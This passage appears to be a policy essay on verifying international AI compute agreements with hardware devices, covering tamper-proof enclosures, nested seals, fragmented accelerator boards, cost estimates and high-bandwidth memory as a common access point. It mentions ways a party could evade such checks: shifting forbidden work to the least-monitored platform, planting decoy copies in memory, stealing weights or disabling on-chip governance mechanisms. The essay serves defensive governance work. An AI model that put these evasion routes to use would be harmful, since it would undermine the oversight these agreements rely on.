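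TamperSec is developing enclosures for AI hardware. Cankaya and colleagues cite Happel's 2026 description of the company's work as an example of tamper-proof enclosures for accelerators. In a recruitment notice on the forum LessWrong, jonathan h wrote that the purpose is to prevent nanometre-scale changes to AI chips, so that attackers can't steal model weights or disable governance mechanisms on the chip. The goal is ambitious, and the company was still looking for an engineer to design and prototype hardware at the time of the notice.

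*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* treats enclosures and seals as one layer of protection, alongside cameras, sensors and possibly guards. Aarne and Petrie suggest placing one bloc's enclosure inside the other's, so that neither bloc has to trust a single manufacturer. Two enclosures would fit around a rack, but not around a module with only a millimetre to spare.

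### Is fragmentation the main obstacle?

One reason to think so is that two governments that distrust each other would hardly have time to develop and inspect a separate device for every board. States might reach an agreement in a hurry after a crisis, and the working draft's target for deployment is weeks or months. NVIDIA's racks alone are going from GB200 to Vera Rubin to Kyber in about three years, so inspectors might approve an adapter just as its tray became obsolete.

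Uneven coverage would let a prover with several kinds of accelerator move forbidden work to the platform with the weakest device, so the least developed adapter would limit the whole agreement. Each government would also object to a device that revealed more about its own machines than about its rival's. The lack of access results partly from fragmentation, because each company has its own closed links and boards. Governments could solve much of both problems by requiring every manufacturer to put the same open socket on the data path.

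If both countries used only H100 servers, one device would fit them all. But the verifier would still face decoy copies in memory, imprecise power readings and incomplete methods for analysing tapped traffic.

If there were twelve incompatible boards, each with a protected point where a device could read the real traffic, the states would need twelve devices. Developing them would be slow and tedious, but engineers know how to design boards. Even if each device cost $50 million to develop and inspect (a guess, and perhaps a high one), all twelve would cost $600 million, a fifth of the price of one cluster of 100,000 accelerators at $30,000 each.

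High-bandwidth memory might eventually offer a common design with good access. Petrie and Aarne note that all leading accelerators use it and that it is simpler and more transferable between accelerators than many other parts. Memory makers have been trying to add processors to it for other reasons. Koopmanschap and Barten count only three producers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Any Chinese producer would also have to take part. This approach would not cover existing accelerators, and both states would have to trust the memory makers' chips.

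Getting trustworthy signals looks harder than dealing with the differences between vendors' servers, at least for an agreement about what accelerators compute. Those differences could still determine whether a working method is ready in time. A sensible first step would be to build a device for one common server and pay a skilled team to fool it. If the team succeeded, adapters would carry the same weakness over to other servers.
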